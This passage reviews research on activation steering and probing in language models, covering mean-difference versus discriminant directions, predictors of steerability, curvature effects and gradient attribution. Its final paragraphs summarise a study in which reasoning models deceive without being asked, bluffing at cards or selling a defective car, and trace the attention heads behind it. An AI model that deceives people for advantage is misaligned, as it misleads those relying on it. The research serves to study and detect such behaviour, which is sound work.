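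There is still a reason to expect the mean difference to do well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, draw on a result from neuroimaging. Multiplying the discriminant by the total covariance of the activations, computed over both groups together, gives a vector parallel to m. In the example with equal groups, the product is (4.5, 2.25), which is 2.25 times (2, 1). Activations with a higher projection on the discriminant therefore tend to be shifted as a whole along m.

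The discriminant may even give weight to an entry that doesn't differ between the groups. Suppose m = (1, 0), both entries have variance 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The discriminant is then proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second entry cancels much of the noise in the first. This makes the behaviour easier to detect, but steering along the discriminant also lowers the second entry, which doesn't happen when the behaviour occurs naturally.

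### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the discriminant and the mean difference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used 13 values of λ plus the mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. The intermediate direction in the table above has λ = τ.

They measured each direction's side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia as the average KL divergence, which measures how far steering changes the model's probabilities for the next token. They steered at six strengths, then interpolated to estimate each direction's effect at the same small KL divergence, so that a direction wouldn't appear more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

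The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of a true answer minus that of the best false answer. For sentiment, the researchers gave the model the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how far steering shifted the odds from words such as "terrible" towards words such as "great". They measured reading by the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept projects higher onto the direction than a random example without the concept.

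In all six combinations of model and concept, the best directions for reading had λ near τ, while the best for steering had λ between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the mean difference. The best reading directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean differences. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness steered the model even though its AUROC of 0.60 was only slightly better than guessing.

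For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker explain most of this with the first-order rule. If only the part of a push that lies along m affects the output, then

effect of v ÷ effect of m ≈ (strength of v ÷ strength of m) × cosine(v, m)

At the reading end of the range, the cosines with m were 0.25 to 0.46. Those directions disturbed neutral text less, so the limit on side effects allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but this was too little to make up for the low cosines. For truthfulness in Qwen, the formula predicted 33 per cent of the mean difference's effect at λ = τ, and the measured effect was 25 per cent. Across the range, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 in every combination. The formula was less accurate about the size of the effects. For truthfulness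 in Gemma, it predicted 33 per cent, but the measured figure was 64 per cent.

### Where the gap is smaller or less certain

Sentiment didn't follow the simple pattern. The best direction for reading steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent better. But the directions came from longer texts than the ones used for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short prompts to compute the directions and to steer, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ then had only 22 to 54 per cent of the mean difference's effect.

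Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma. The mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect, and the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly. The best directions for steering were still closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading were, but the mean difference itself was a poor choice.

The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in a sweep over ten layers of each model, which used a coarser set of directions. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The size of the effects varied more than the ordering. In Llama, the mean difference changed the truthfulness score by 0.455 at layer 10 and by 0.011 at layer 28. At layers 20 and 24 of Qwen, an intermediate direction had more than twice the effect of the mean difference.

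Changing how the push works can also change which direction works best. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test by rotating activations towards each direction, and the ordering held in the four combinations that reached the required side effect. For truthfulness in Llama, an intermediate direction now had 1.73 times the effect of the mean difference. But their procedure rotated some activations more than others. For the intermediate directions in Llama and Qwen, it acted more strongly on the test prompts than on neutral text, which favoured those directions in the comparison.

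The gap was smallest for a third concept, whether the model is unable to answer a question. Steering towards "unknown" made the models say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model's wrong answers were inconsistent, the mean difference raised the rate of these answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The direction chosen for reading raised it by 32, 28 and 18, so only Llama showed a clear gap.

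Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Measured by AUROC, a transferred reading direction kept 81 to 91 per cent of the advantage over chance that the receiving model's own direction had. A transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect, and did worse than the reading direction in 11 of 12 comparisons. But AUROC can stay close to 1 despite a large loss of separation. Measured by d′ instead, the reading direction did better in nine of the 12.

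The mean difference is therefore a sensible default for steering, though one or two intermediate directions are also worth trying on the tuning examples. The discriminant is better for monitoring, where the aim is to detect the behaviour without changing it. These recommendations are based on results for only three concepts in three models. The side-effect limit also covers only neutral text, so two directions that disturb Wikipedia sentences equally may disturb answers to questions by different amounts.

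### Cosines close to zero

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, report a much wider gap. They used 1,255 questions about climate and studied four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to the future. For each value, they trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to detect whether a question involved that value. They also computed the mean difference between the model's activations under a prompt that gave it a persona stressing the value and its activations under a neutral prompt.

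The cosine similarities between the classifier directions and their matching mean differences were 0.093, 0.019, 0.020 and 0.011. Directions from a single pair and from principal components were almost as far from the classifier directions, with cosines of at most 0.082.

These cosines need a baseline, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In this model's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has an average size of 0.012, and only 5 per cent exceed 0.031 in size. Pan and colleagues call their cosines comparable to this baseline, but six of the 12 exceed 0.031, and chance would produce fewer than one. Real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions, so unrelated directions estimated from them can have larger cosines than random ones, and the excess may mean little. The overlap is tiny either way, since at a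 cosine of 0.093 less than 1 per cent of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

The choice of estimator can't be the whole explanation. A discriminant and a mean difference computed from the same examples always have a positive cosine, and Sadeghi and Becker's cosines were at least 0.25. Pan and colleagues changed the data as well as the estimator. Their classifier learned what a question was about, while their mean difference captured how the model's state changed when it was prompted to stress a value. There is little reason to expect those two directions to match closely, even with the same estimator.

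A near-zero cosine also doesn't show that the classifier direction fails to steer. Pan and colleagues describe these directions as "causally inert", but in their own tests on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the directions steered about as well as the mean differences. A judge model compared steered replies with unsteered ones. The steered replies' win rate on the intended value exceeded their average win rate on the other three values by 5.8 percentage points for the classifier directions and 5.9 for the mean differences.

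The mean differences did so poorly partly because they resembled one another, with cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.87 in that model. All four compared a persona with a neutral prompt, so they all included whatever a persona adds regardless of its values. Pan and colleagues interpret this shared part as a general tendency to be opinionated.

A small matrix calculation removes the overlap between the directions. Let G be the matrix of dot products between them, and w the list of projections the combined push should have on them. Steering with the coefficients G⁻¹w gives exactly those projections. For two unit-length directions with a cosine of 0.7, a push of 1 along the first and 0 along the second needs coefficients of 1.96 and −1.37. Its projections are 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 ≈ 1 on the first direction and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 ≈ 0 on the second.

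This correction raised the net effect of the mean differences from 5.9 to 14.0 points on the 3B model, but only from 1.0 to 3.4 on the 8B model. Simply instructing the 3B model to emphasise the intended value scored 16.9, which was not significantly different from the corrected steering.

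## Why some contrast directions fail to move the behaviour

Steering with a direction can have little effect, or push some replies the wrong way, even when the direction comes from well-matched examples. As Braun recounts, Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They found that the effect varied greatly between inputs, and that on many inputs steering made the intended answer less likely. Part of the problem was that the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training pairs were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the difficulty seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the model.

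### How an average hides reversals

An average change in the behaviour score can hide prompts on which steering fails. Suppose steering changes the score by +2 on six prompts, 0 on one and −1 on three. The average change is +0.9, the same as for a vector that adds 0.9 on every prompt, even though steering did nothing or the reverse on four of the ten prompts. The simplest way to tell the two vectors apart is to also report the reversed fraction, which is the share of prompts on which the score moves the wrong way (called anti-steerable prompts in the literature). It is 30 per cent for the first vector and zero for the second.

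Steerability summarises the effect of steering over a range of strengths. The researcher averages the score over the test prompts at each strength and fits a straight line to the averages. The slope is the steerability. If the average score is −1.0 at strength −1, 0.2 at strength 0 and 1.0 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.0.

The slope is also an average over prompts, so it hides reversals. The slope depends on the vector's length as well, because strength 1 usually means adding the mean difference m at its original length. If the score responds linearly, a vector twice as long in the same direction has twice the slope. The reversed fraction is less sensitive to length, because for small pushes the sign of the change depends only on the direction.

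### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours can be steered. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets covering personality, political and ethical views, and potentially dangerous tendencies such as willingness to manipulate people. For each behaviour, Braun computed the mean activation difference at layer 13 from 250 pairs that differed only in the answer, then tested steering on 500 different questions, scoring it by the logit difference between the two answers.

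Steering raised the score on average but lowered it on about a third of the test questions. That fraction ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. For the six least steerable behaviours it was around half, as one would expect from a direction unrelated to the behaviour.

A shortage of examples can't explain most of these failures. For most behaviours, vectors from only 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, so more examples of the same kind would hardly have changed the direction.

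### Agreement among the pair differences

The first of Braun's two predictors is directional agreement. Let dᵢ = a₊ᵢ − a₋ᵢ be the difference for pair i. Directional agreement is the average cosine between these differences and their mean:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, m)

Two datasets can have the same mean difference but very different agreement. If the differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), then m = (2, 0) and the agreement is 0.89. If they are (2, 4) and (2, −4), m is still (2, 0), but the agreement is only 0.45 and m describes neither pair well.

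Behaviours whose individual activation differences agreed more in direction tended to rank as more steerable. Steering also tended to have a larger average effect on them and to backfire on a smaller fraction of examples. For the least steerable behaviours, many individual differences were nearly perpendicular to the mean difference.

The lengths of the differences give a rough estimate of this gap. Differences that point different ways partly cancel in the average, which makes m shorter. If all the differences have the same length, the agreement equals the length of m divided by that length. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as m for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, which corresponds to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The relative spread of the lengths hardly differed between the two groups,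 so disagreement about direction is the more likely problem.

Small samples bias agreement upwards because each pair's difference is included in the mean it is compared with. Even N perpendicular differences of equal length have an agreement of 1/√N, which is 0.32 for ten pairs and 0.06 for 250. Comparing each difference with the mean of the other pairs removes this bias.

### Separation along the mean-difference line

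Braun's other predictor is how well the two groups separate along the direction used for steering. To compute it, take the midpoint μ between the group averages and give each activation a the coordinate

κ = 2(a − μ) · m / ‖m‖²

where ‖m‖ is the length of m. The group averages are then at 1 and −1, and the discriminability index d′ is 2 divided by the typical spread within a group. With a spread of 2, d′ is 1, and if the groups follow bell curves, 31 per cent of the examples without the behaviour lie on the side of the midpoint that belongs to the behaviour.

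Braun found that d′ also predicted the steerability rank, the average effect and the reversed fraction. The two predictors correlated with each other, so they aren't independent evidence.

How well a classifier separates the activations is a poor substitute for measuring their separation along the mean-difference line. Some direction can almost always separate 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. When Braun projected the activations on directions from Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression, even the hard-to-steer behaviours showed little or no overlap. In the examples shown, d′ along the discriminant was still lower for hard-to-steer behaviours, but its ranking of the 36 behaviours did not significantly match the ranking along the mean-difference line.

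### Seven ways to write the prompts

Braun then asked whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. Each prompt combined a question with an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or any mix of these, which gave seven prompt types.

The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type was consistently better than the rest. The reversed fraction ranged from 29 to 43 per cent across the types. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average increase in the logit difference ranged from 2.12 to 3.15, and 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of questions moved the wrong way.

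Behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt type were usually hard to steer with the others. For many pairs of prompt types, the correlation of their effects across behaviours was above 0.8. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better prompts can't fix poor reliability. But correlations across individual questions were much weaker, and some were negative, so different vectors for the same behaviour often failed on different questions. A fixed property of the behaviour doesn't explain this.

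In this comparison, adding instructions and worked examples to the prompts made the pair differences agree more closely in direction, but the resulting vectors didn't steer better. One likely reason is that every pair contained the same two opposing instructions, so the differences shared whatever those instructions added. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but not for choosing between formats. However, the tests all used multiple-choice questions in the same format as the answer-only training prompts, which may have favoured the vectors built from those prompts.

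### The same predictors in six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They built mean-difference vectors from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. Besides directional agreement, they used a signal-to-noise ratio:

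SNR = ‖m‖² / (total variance₊ + total variance₋)

d′ includes only the variation along m, while the SNR uses each group's total variance, which is the sum of its variances over all dimensions. If m = (2, 0) and each group has variances of 1 and 9 along the two axes, d′ is 2 but the SNR is 4/(10 + 10) = 0.2.

The table gives the correlation between each predictor and steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer. The Pearson correlation, unlike the rank correlation, measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

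| Model | SNR, Pearson | SNR, rank | Agreement, Pearson | Agreement, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The SNR, which Bhattarai and Alhanai call the best predictor, has the higher Pearson correlation in five of the six models, but agreement has the higher rank correlation in all six. Most of the differences are small, and either measure would do. The results, from newer models and a wider range of datasets, support Braun's finding that agreement and separation predict steerability.

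Over all the models together, the Pearson correlation between the SNR and steerability was 0.76, so the SNR accounts for about 58 per cent of the variance in steerability. After Bhattarai and Alhanai removed each dataset's average level, the correlation was still 0.74, though the rank correlation fell to 0.56. The SNR may therefore also help in choosing a layer for a given behaviour. But a longer m raises the SNR and may also raise the slope simply by making the push stronger, so some of the correlation could come from the length of m alone.

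### When one line is not enough

Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single line can't approximate well. Steering with a fixed vector adds the same shift to every activation. If flattery about a poem and flattery about a political opinion require different shifts, their average may suit neither. We would then expect low agreement, and neither more examples nor different prompts would help much.

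Agreement would also be low if the behaviour had a single direction but the mean difference missed it because the pairs differed in other ways too. Bhattarai and Alhanai studied this with artificial activations. Each activation was the sum of a known behaviour direction and a random selection of other directions, so they could compare the mean difference with the true direction. The cosine between the two had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the SNR and 0.90 with agreement. The number of other active directions mattered much less (−0.33 for both), and the maximum overlap between directions made almost no difference.

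These results show that both measures can detect a poorly recovered direction. But the artificial activations were built with a true direction, so the results can't show that poor recovery explains the failures in real models. If the direction was poorly recovered, the remedy is a cleaner contrast, but a behaviour with several directions needs several vectors. Grouping the pairs by topic and computing agreement within each group can help distinguish the two cases. If agreement is high within topics but low across them, the behaviour probably has several directions, at least on those examples.

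Both studies acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A well-defined representation of the behaviour could produce both high agreement and successful steering, without the agreement causing the success. Braun's prompt comparison is the closest either study comes to an experiment, and higher agreement did not improve steering in that comparison.

### When the response curves sharply

A vector can also fail because the output responds to it in a strongly non-linear way. For a larger push, the first-order rule needs a second term:

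change in M ≈ c (v · g) + ½c² (v · Hv)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. This curvature also causes errors in gradient estimates. A small part of a vector can dominate the second term if H is large in that direction.

Suppose M is the log-probability of the desired first word. A steering vector of length one has a component of 0.98 along a direction where M has a constant slope of 1, and a component of 0.2 along a direction where M has the same initial slope but a curvature of −50. The second component accounts for only 4 per cent of the squared length. Adding c times the vector changes M by 1.18c − c². Without the second component, the change is 0.98c.

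| Strength c | Change in M, whole vector | Change in M, curved part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| 1 | +0.18 | +0.98 |
| 2 | −1.64 | +1.96 |

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for such directions in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They computed the Hessian of the loss, −log p(desired first token), with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts. The "sharp" directions were the 15 eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. In theory, the loss usually curves upwards along these directions, so a large enough push either way makes the desired token less likely.

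Azizi and colleagues tested four behaviours (positive sentiment, correcting misconceptions, respectful replies and refusal) at three layers of each model, for 36 conditions in all. The sharp directions held about 1 to 5 per cent of the mean difference's squared length. When the researchers isolated the part of the mean difference that lay along these directions, rescaled it and steered with it, reversal rates were 53 to 100 per cent.

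Those rates are weaker evidence than they appear. A prompt counted as reversed if the undesired token was more likely than the desired one after steering, even if the unsteered model already preferred it. If the model already favoured the undesired token on 70 per cent of prompts, a vector with no effect would have a reversal rate of 70 per cent. Random directions had rates of 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions. Rescaling also exaggerates the sharp part, which has 1 to 5 per cent of the original vector's squared length, or 10 to 22 per cent of its length. Scaling it up to full length makes it about 4.5 to 10 times as strong.

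Removing the sharp part is a better test because it measures the effect of changing the vector. The cleaned vector had a cosine above 0.97 with the original, but it gave better scores on generated text in all 25 conditions. The largest differences were for refusal. The unsteered Qwen model refused 78 per cent of harmful requests. Steering towards refusal with the original vector reduced this to between 36 and 44 per cent, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88 and 98 per cent. Reversing the sign of the original vector worked less well, giving 68 per cent refusals at layer 10, compared with 98 per cent for the cleaned vector. The gains for correcting misconceptions were much smaller, between 0.011 and 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a repeat with 200 completions per condition.

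This is evidence that a small part of the vector can cause much of the failure, at least at the strengths tested. But Azizi and colleagues compared the two vectors at the same strength, 3 or 5 times the mean difference, rather than at strengths that gave equal side effects. In Llama, removing the sharp part reduced the disturbance to the model's next-token probabilities to between a quarter and a third of its original size. The original vector might also have done better at a lower strength. Removing too much can also do harm. For correcting misconceptions in Llama, removing five directions gave the best results, and removing 25 gave worse ones.

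### When the vector favours the likelier answer

A direction labelled "correct" may instead represent how likely the model is to give an answer. Models are often more likely to give correct answers than wrong ones, so contrasting correct answers with wrong ones also contrasts likely answers with unlikely ones on most questions.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that many contrast directions represent an answer's probability, which they define as the total probability of all the texts that give that answer. They hypothesise that activations after an answer are ordered along a shared direction by this probability, and that steering along that direction favours whichever answer was already more likely.

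They tested the first claim by training a linear probe to rank pairs of wrong answers by probability, with no correct answers in the training data. On held-out science questions with four options, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct 78 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50 per cent for the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token. A probe trained only to rank answers by probability can therefore appear to detect correctness.

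To build a steering vector for Gemma-3-4B, Yu and colleagues averaged correct-minus-wrong differences over only the questions on which the model preferred the correct answer. They then applied this fixed vector to new questions about social bias and safety. The answer the model already preferred gained more log-probability than the other, whether it was correct or wrong. They steered with at most a tenth of the mean difference, so the sharp curvature that matters at high strengths is a less likely explanation for this result.

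A vector that strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers could pass a test based on averages. Suppose it raises the log-odds of the preferred answer by 0.5 on every question, and the model prefers the correct answer on 80 per cent of them. The average change towards correct answers is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, even though the vector pushes the model further towards the wrong answer on the other 20 per cent.

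The steering result comes from one model and two datasets, and the way the vector was built made a reversal more likely. If b is the shift due to correctness and p the shift due to probability, pairs from questions where the model prefers the correct answer differ by b + p, and pairs from questions where it prefers the wrong answer differ by b − p. A vector built only from the first kind of pair keeps all of p. An equal mix would cancel p, just as balancing the answer letters cancels the effect of the letter. The experiment therefore shows that preference can contaminate a correctness vector enough to reverse its effect, but it doesn't rule out a correctness direction.

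Some evidence suggests that b is small compared with p. Yu and colleagues built a separate vector from each of the two kinds of question, and the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection, as they would if p dominated. But a projection fitted to the same data tends to show the axes along which the two sets differ most, so the full vectors may be less opposed.

This explanation could also account for some of the correlation between agreement and steerability. Yu and colleagues found that pairs whose answers differed more in probability had longer and more consistent activation differences. Vectors built from these pairs steered more strongly, mostly because the vectors were longer. A clear preference between the answers might therefore produce both high agreement and a steep slope.

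It might also explain why Im and Li found that the mean difference lowered the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour when the model already preferred that answer. This would happen if the model preferred the other answer on most of the questions used to build the vector, because the vector would then point towards unlikely answers. One would have to check their data to see whether this was the case.

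### Checks before steering and in test runs

Several of these diagnostics need no steering at all, as the table shows.

| Check | What it requires | What a poor result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | Activations already saved for the mean difference | Several directions, or pairs that differ in other ways |
| d′ along m, or the SNR | The same activations | A weak or noisy contrast |
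| How often the model already prefers the labelled answer | One unsteered run per question | A vector that tracks the model's preference |
| Share of squared length along sharp directions | Gradients at slightly shifted versions of the vector | Failures at high strength |
| Steerability and reversed fraction | Steered runs on test prompts | A measured failure |

Finding the sharp directions takes more computation than the other checks before steering. Azizi and colleagues ran 40 iterations on 12 prompts and computed two gradients per prompt in each iteration, or about 960 gradients per layer. This took around 40 seconds on one graphics processor.

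No check has a threshold that guarantees success, so the researcher still needs to run a pilot on the tuning prompts. With 100 prompts, a reversed fraction of 30 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The pattern of reversals can then help to explain it. If they occur mainly where the unsteered model gave the other answer a higher probability, the researcher should rebuild the vector from a balanced mix of questions. If they appear only at high strengths, they suggest curvature, and the simplest fix to try is a weaker push. If they cluster in certain topics, separate vectors for those topics may work better.

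## Scoring directions with gradients

A mean difference is computed from activations alone, so it may point along a direction that hardly affects the output. Gradient methods work back from the behaviour score M to the activations. One backward pass estimates how much M would change if the activation along each direction changed.

### From an exact change to a slope

Let C be a completion the model wrote, such as a flattering reply about a poem, and let M be the log-probability of C given the prompt. To find out how much a direction d of length one contributed to C, set the activation's projection on d to its average value and leave the rest alone. If ā is the average activation over a large, varied set of prompts, the edited activation is

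a′ = a − ((a − ā) · d) d

The exact contribution of d is M(a) − M(a′), the drop in log-probability that this edit causes. Measuring it requires a separate run for each direction.

The gradient replaces those runs with an estimate. Moving a distance x along d changes entry j of the activation by x dⱼ, and M changes at the rate gⱼ for each unit of change in that entry. The chain rule adds up the effects:

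slope of M along d = Σⱼ gⱼ dⱼ = g · d

The edit moves the activation by −(a − ā) · d along d. Multiplying by the slope gives the change in M, and reversing the sign gives the estimated contribution:

attribution of d = (g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The second factor is the excess activation, the amount by which the projection exceeds its average. A positive attribution means that d's activation made the completion more likely. The attribution is also positive when both factors are negative. For example, a refusal latent with an excess of −1.5 and a slope of −0.8 scores +1.2, which means that its unusually low activation made the flattering reply more likely.

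The sign convention differs between papers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing take the gradient of the log-loss, which is −M, so they negate the product to get the same score. Kramár and colleagues estimate the change that replacing the activation would cause, g · (a_other − a), which is negative when the original activation supported the behaviour.

Kramár and colleagues also use the activation from another prompt as a baseline. If both prompts contain poems, a poetry latent is about equally active in both and scores close to zero. The same latent could score highly against an average over all kinds of text. The right baseline therefore depends on whether the question is what distinguishes two prompts or what is unusual about one.

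### Three latents and three rankings

Suppose three SAE latents are candidates for explaining the flattering reply. The figures are invented.

| Latent | Excess activation | Slope of M | Attribution | Estimated probability of the reply after removing the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 90% of original |
| Hyperbole | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 82% of original |
| Praise | 2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 30% of original |

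The poetry direction ranks first by activation because the user sent a poem. Hyperbole ranks first by gradient, and praise ranks first by attribution. The last column follows from the attributions, since lowering a log-probability by 1.2 multiplies the probability by e^−1.2, or about 0.30.

The gradient ranking is still useful for steering. Adding one unit of each direction should raise M by 0.02 for poetry, 2 for hyperbole and 0.6 for praise, so hyperbole is the best candidate for producing more replies like this one.

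Attributions of SAE latents don't add up to a total, because the latents' directions overlap. If d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and only the second latent is active, with a = 5d₂ = (3, 4), the projection on d₁ is still 3. Dupre la Tour and Mossing score latents by their projections, for simplicity, so a latent's score can reflect the activity of another latent whose direction overlaps with its own. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) instead uses the activation z that the SAE computes for the latent. Removing the latent then subtracts z d, and a latent with z = 0 scores zero.

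### What activations alone cannot reveal

Suppose two entries of the activation are equal on every prompt, and M equals the second entry. Across prompts, M rises by 1 whenever the first entry rises by 1, so a regression on the first entry gives a slope of 1. But changing only the first entry has no effect on M. The slope is a wrong estimate of that effect because the two entries always change together in the data.

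Guo and colleagues prove more generally that recorded activations and outputs aren't enough to determine the effect of a push in directions along which the data doesn't vary, unless one makes strong assumptions about how the model responds. This limit applies to correlations, probes and mean differences. Their test groups contained at most 11 prompts each, and 11 points can vary along at most ten dimensions, so nearly all of a typical steering push lay in directions along which the data didn't vary. A gradient measures the slope in those directions directly.

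They tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using short tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical method had ranked first hardly changed that probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both results closely.

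The gradient predicted the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of all single-latent removals that had any effect, depending on the model. Linear probes did so for 17 to 35 per cent. The probes' figure is below chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probes read only the final token, so they predicted no change for latents active only earlier in the prompt. Probes that averaged over positions avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

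Gradients also helped to choose latents. In 16 of 28 comparisons, the latent with the steepest average slope responded most per unit of steering. The statistical method picked the most responsive latent in three comparisons, and the probe picked it in one. When the researchers removed whole sets of latents, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by probes or correlations in every task and model, and in most of them also had larger effects than those chosen by mean differences. These are effects on the probability of a fixed short answer, so they may not carry over to flattery in free text.

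The estimates are most reliable for small changes. For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of actual to predicted steering effects was 1.00 in all four models. At five times a latent's highest observed activation, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half. Replacing entire activations can also be too large a change for accurate estimates. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that attribution scores for connections between components explained only 27 per cent of the variance in exact patching effects. Integrated gradients, which average the slope over the whole change, are one way to correct such errors.

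### Averaging over tokens and prompts

A score from one token of one prompt partly reflects incidental wording. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that SAE latents have an advantage over the pixels of a saliency map here. A latent has the same direction at every token of every prompt, so its scores can be averaged:

average attribution = mean over prompts and tokens of (g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

If the noise is independent between prompts, averaging over N prompts divides it by √N. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of completions in one case study and 148 in another, which would reduce independent noise to about a sixth and a twelfth of its level in a single pair. Tokens in the same prompt share a context, so averaging over 100 of them usually reduces noise by less than a factor of ten.

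Each prompt's activation must be multiplied by its slope before averaging across prompts. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and M has a slope of 0.5 along it when it is active and zero otherwise. With zero as the baseline, the average of the products is 0.5, but multiplying the average activation of 1 by the average slope of 0.05 gives 0.05. The difference of 0.45 is the covariance between activation and slope. Guo and colleagues found that this covariance outweighed the product of the averages for a substantial share of latents.

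Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the scores so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. This suits a search for components that matter on any prompt, but it also stops noise from averaging to zero. If a latent has no effect and its scores follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average absolute score settles at about 0.8 as prompts are added. The signed average is more appropriate for a direction that should consistently promote flattery. A latent that scores +1.2 on half the prompts and −1.2 on the other half doesn't do this, and its signed average is zero.

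### Subtracting the score for another completion

Many latents make a flattering reply more likely for reasons unrelated to flattery. For example, a latent for literary criticism makes any reply about the poem more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore also compute attributions for a second completion C′ of the same prompt, one without the behaviour, and subtract them from the first completion's attributions.

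The two completions share their activations at the prompt tokens, so only the gradients differ there and the subtraction simplifies to

attribution for C − attribution for C′ = ((g_C − g_C′) · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Subtracting a latent's score for the frank reply, C′, from its score for the flattering reply, C, gives its attribution for the single score M = log p(C) − log p(C′). Suppose the literary-criticism latent has an excess activation of 4 and slopes of 0.5 for the flattering reply and 0.45 for the frank one. Its scores are 2.0 and 1.8, and the difference is 0.2. The praise latent has an excess activation of 2 and slopes of 0.6 and −0.2, so its scores are 1.2 and −0.4, and the difference is 1.6. Literary criticism ranks first when only the flattering reply is scored, but praise ranks first after the subtraction.

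Subtraction reduces noise only if the two completions share most of it. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between the two scores' noise is r, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). This is 0.45 at r = 0.9 but 1.41 at r = 0, which is worse than not subtracting. Completions of the same prompt should share much of their noise, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing argue for the subtraction without testing its effect on noise.

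Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied deception with a similar comparison. They put four reasoning models in five situations where deception was advantageous, such as bluffing at cards or selling a defective car, without asking the models to deceive. By sampling 50 continuations from selected points in the models' reasoning, they found sentences that raised the deception rate by more than 30 percentage points. They paired each sentence with an honest continuation of the same text, then used attribution patching to rank attention heads. For each head, they estimated how the log-probability of the deceptive sentence would change if the head's activation in the deceptive branch were replaced with its activation in the honest one.

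The heads chosen using the card game made up 0.8 to 8.3 per cent of the total. Actually swapping their activations lowered the deceptive sentence's geometric mean probability per token by 31 to 77 per cent in the other four situations. Swapping those of random heads usually lowered it by less than 15 per cent, though by about 27 per cent in one model.

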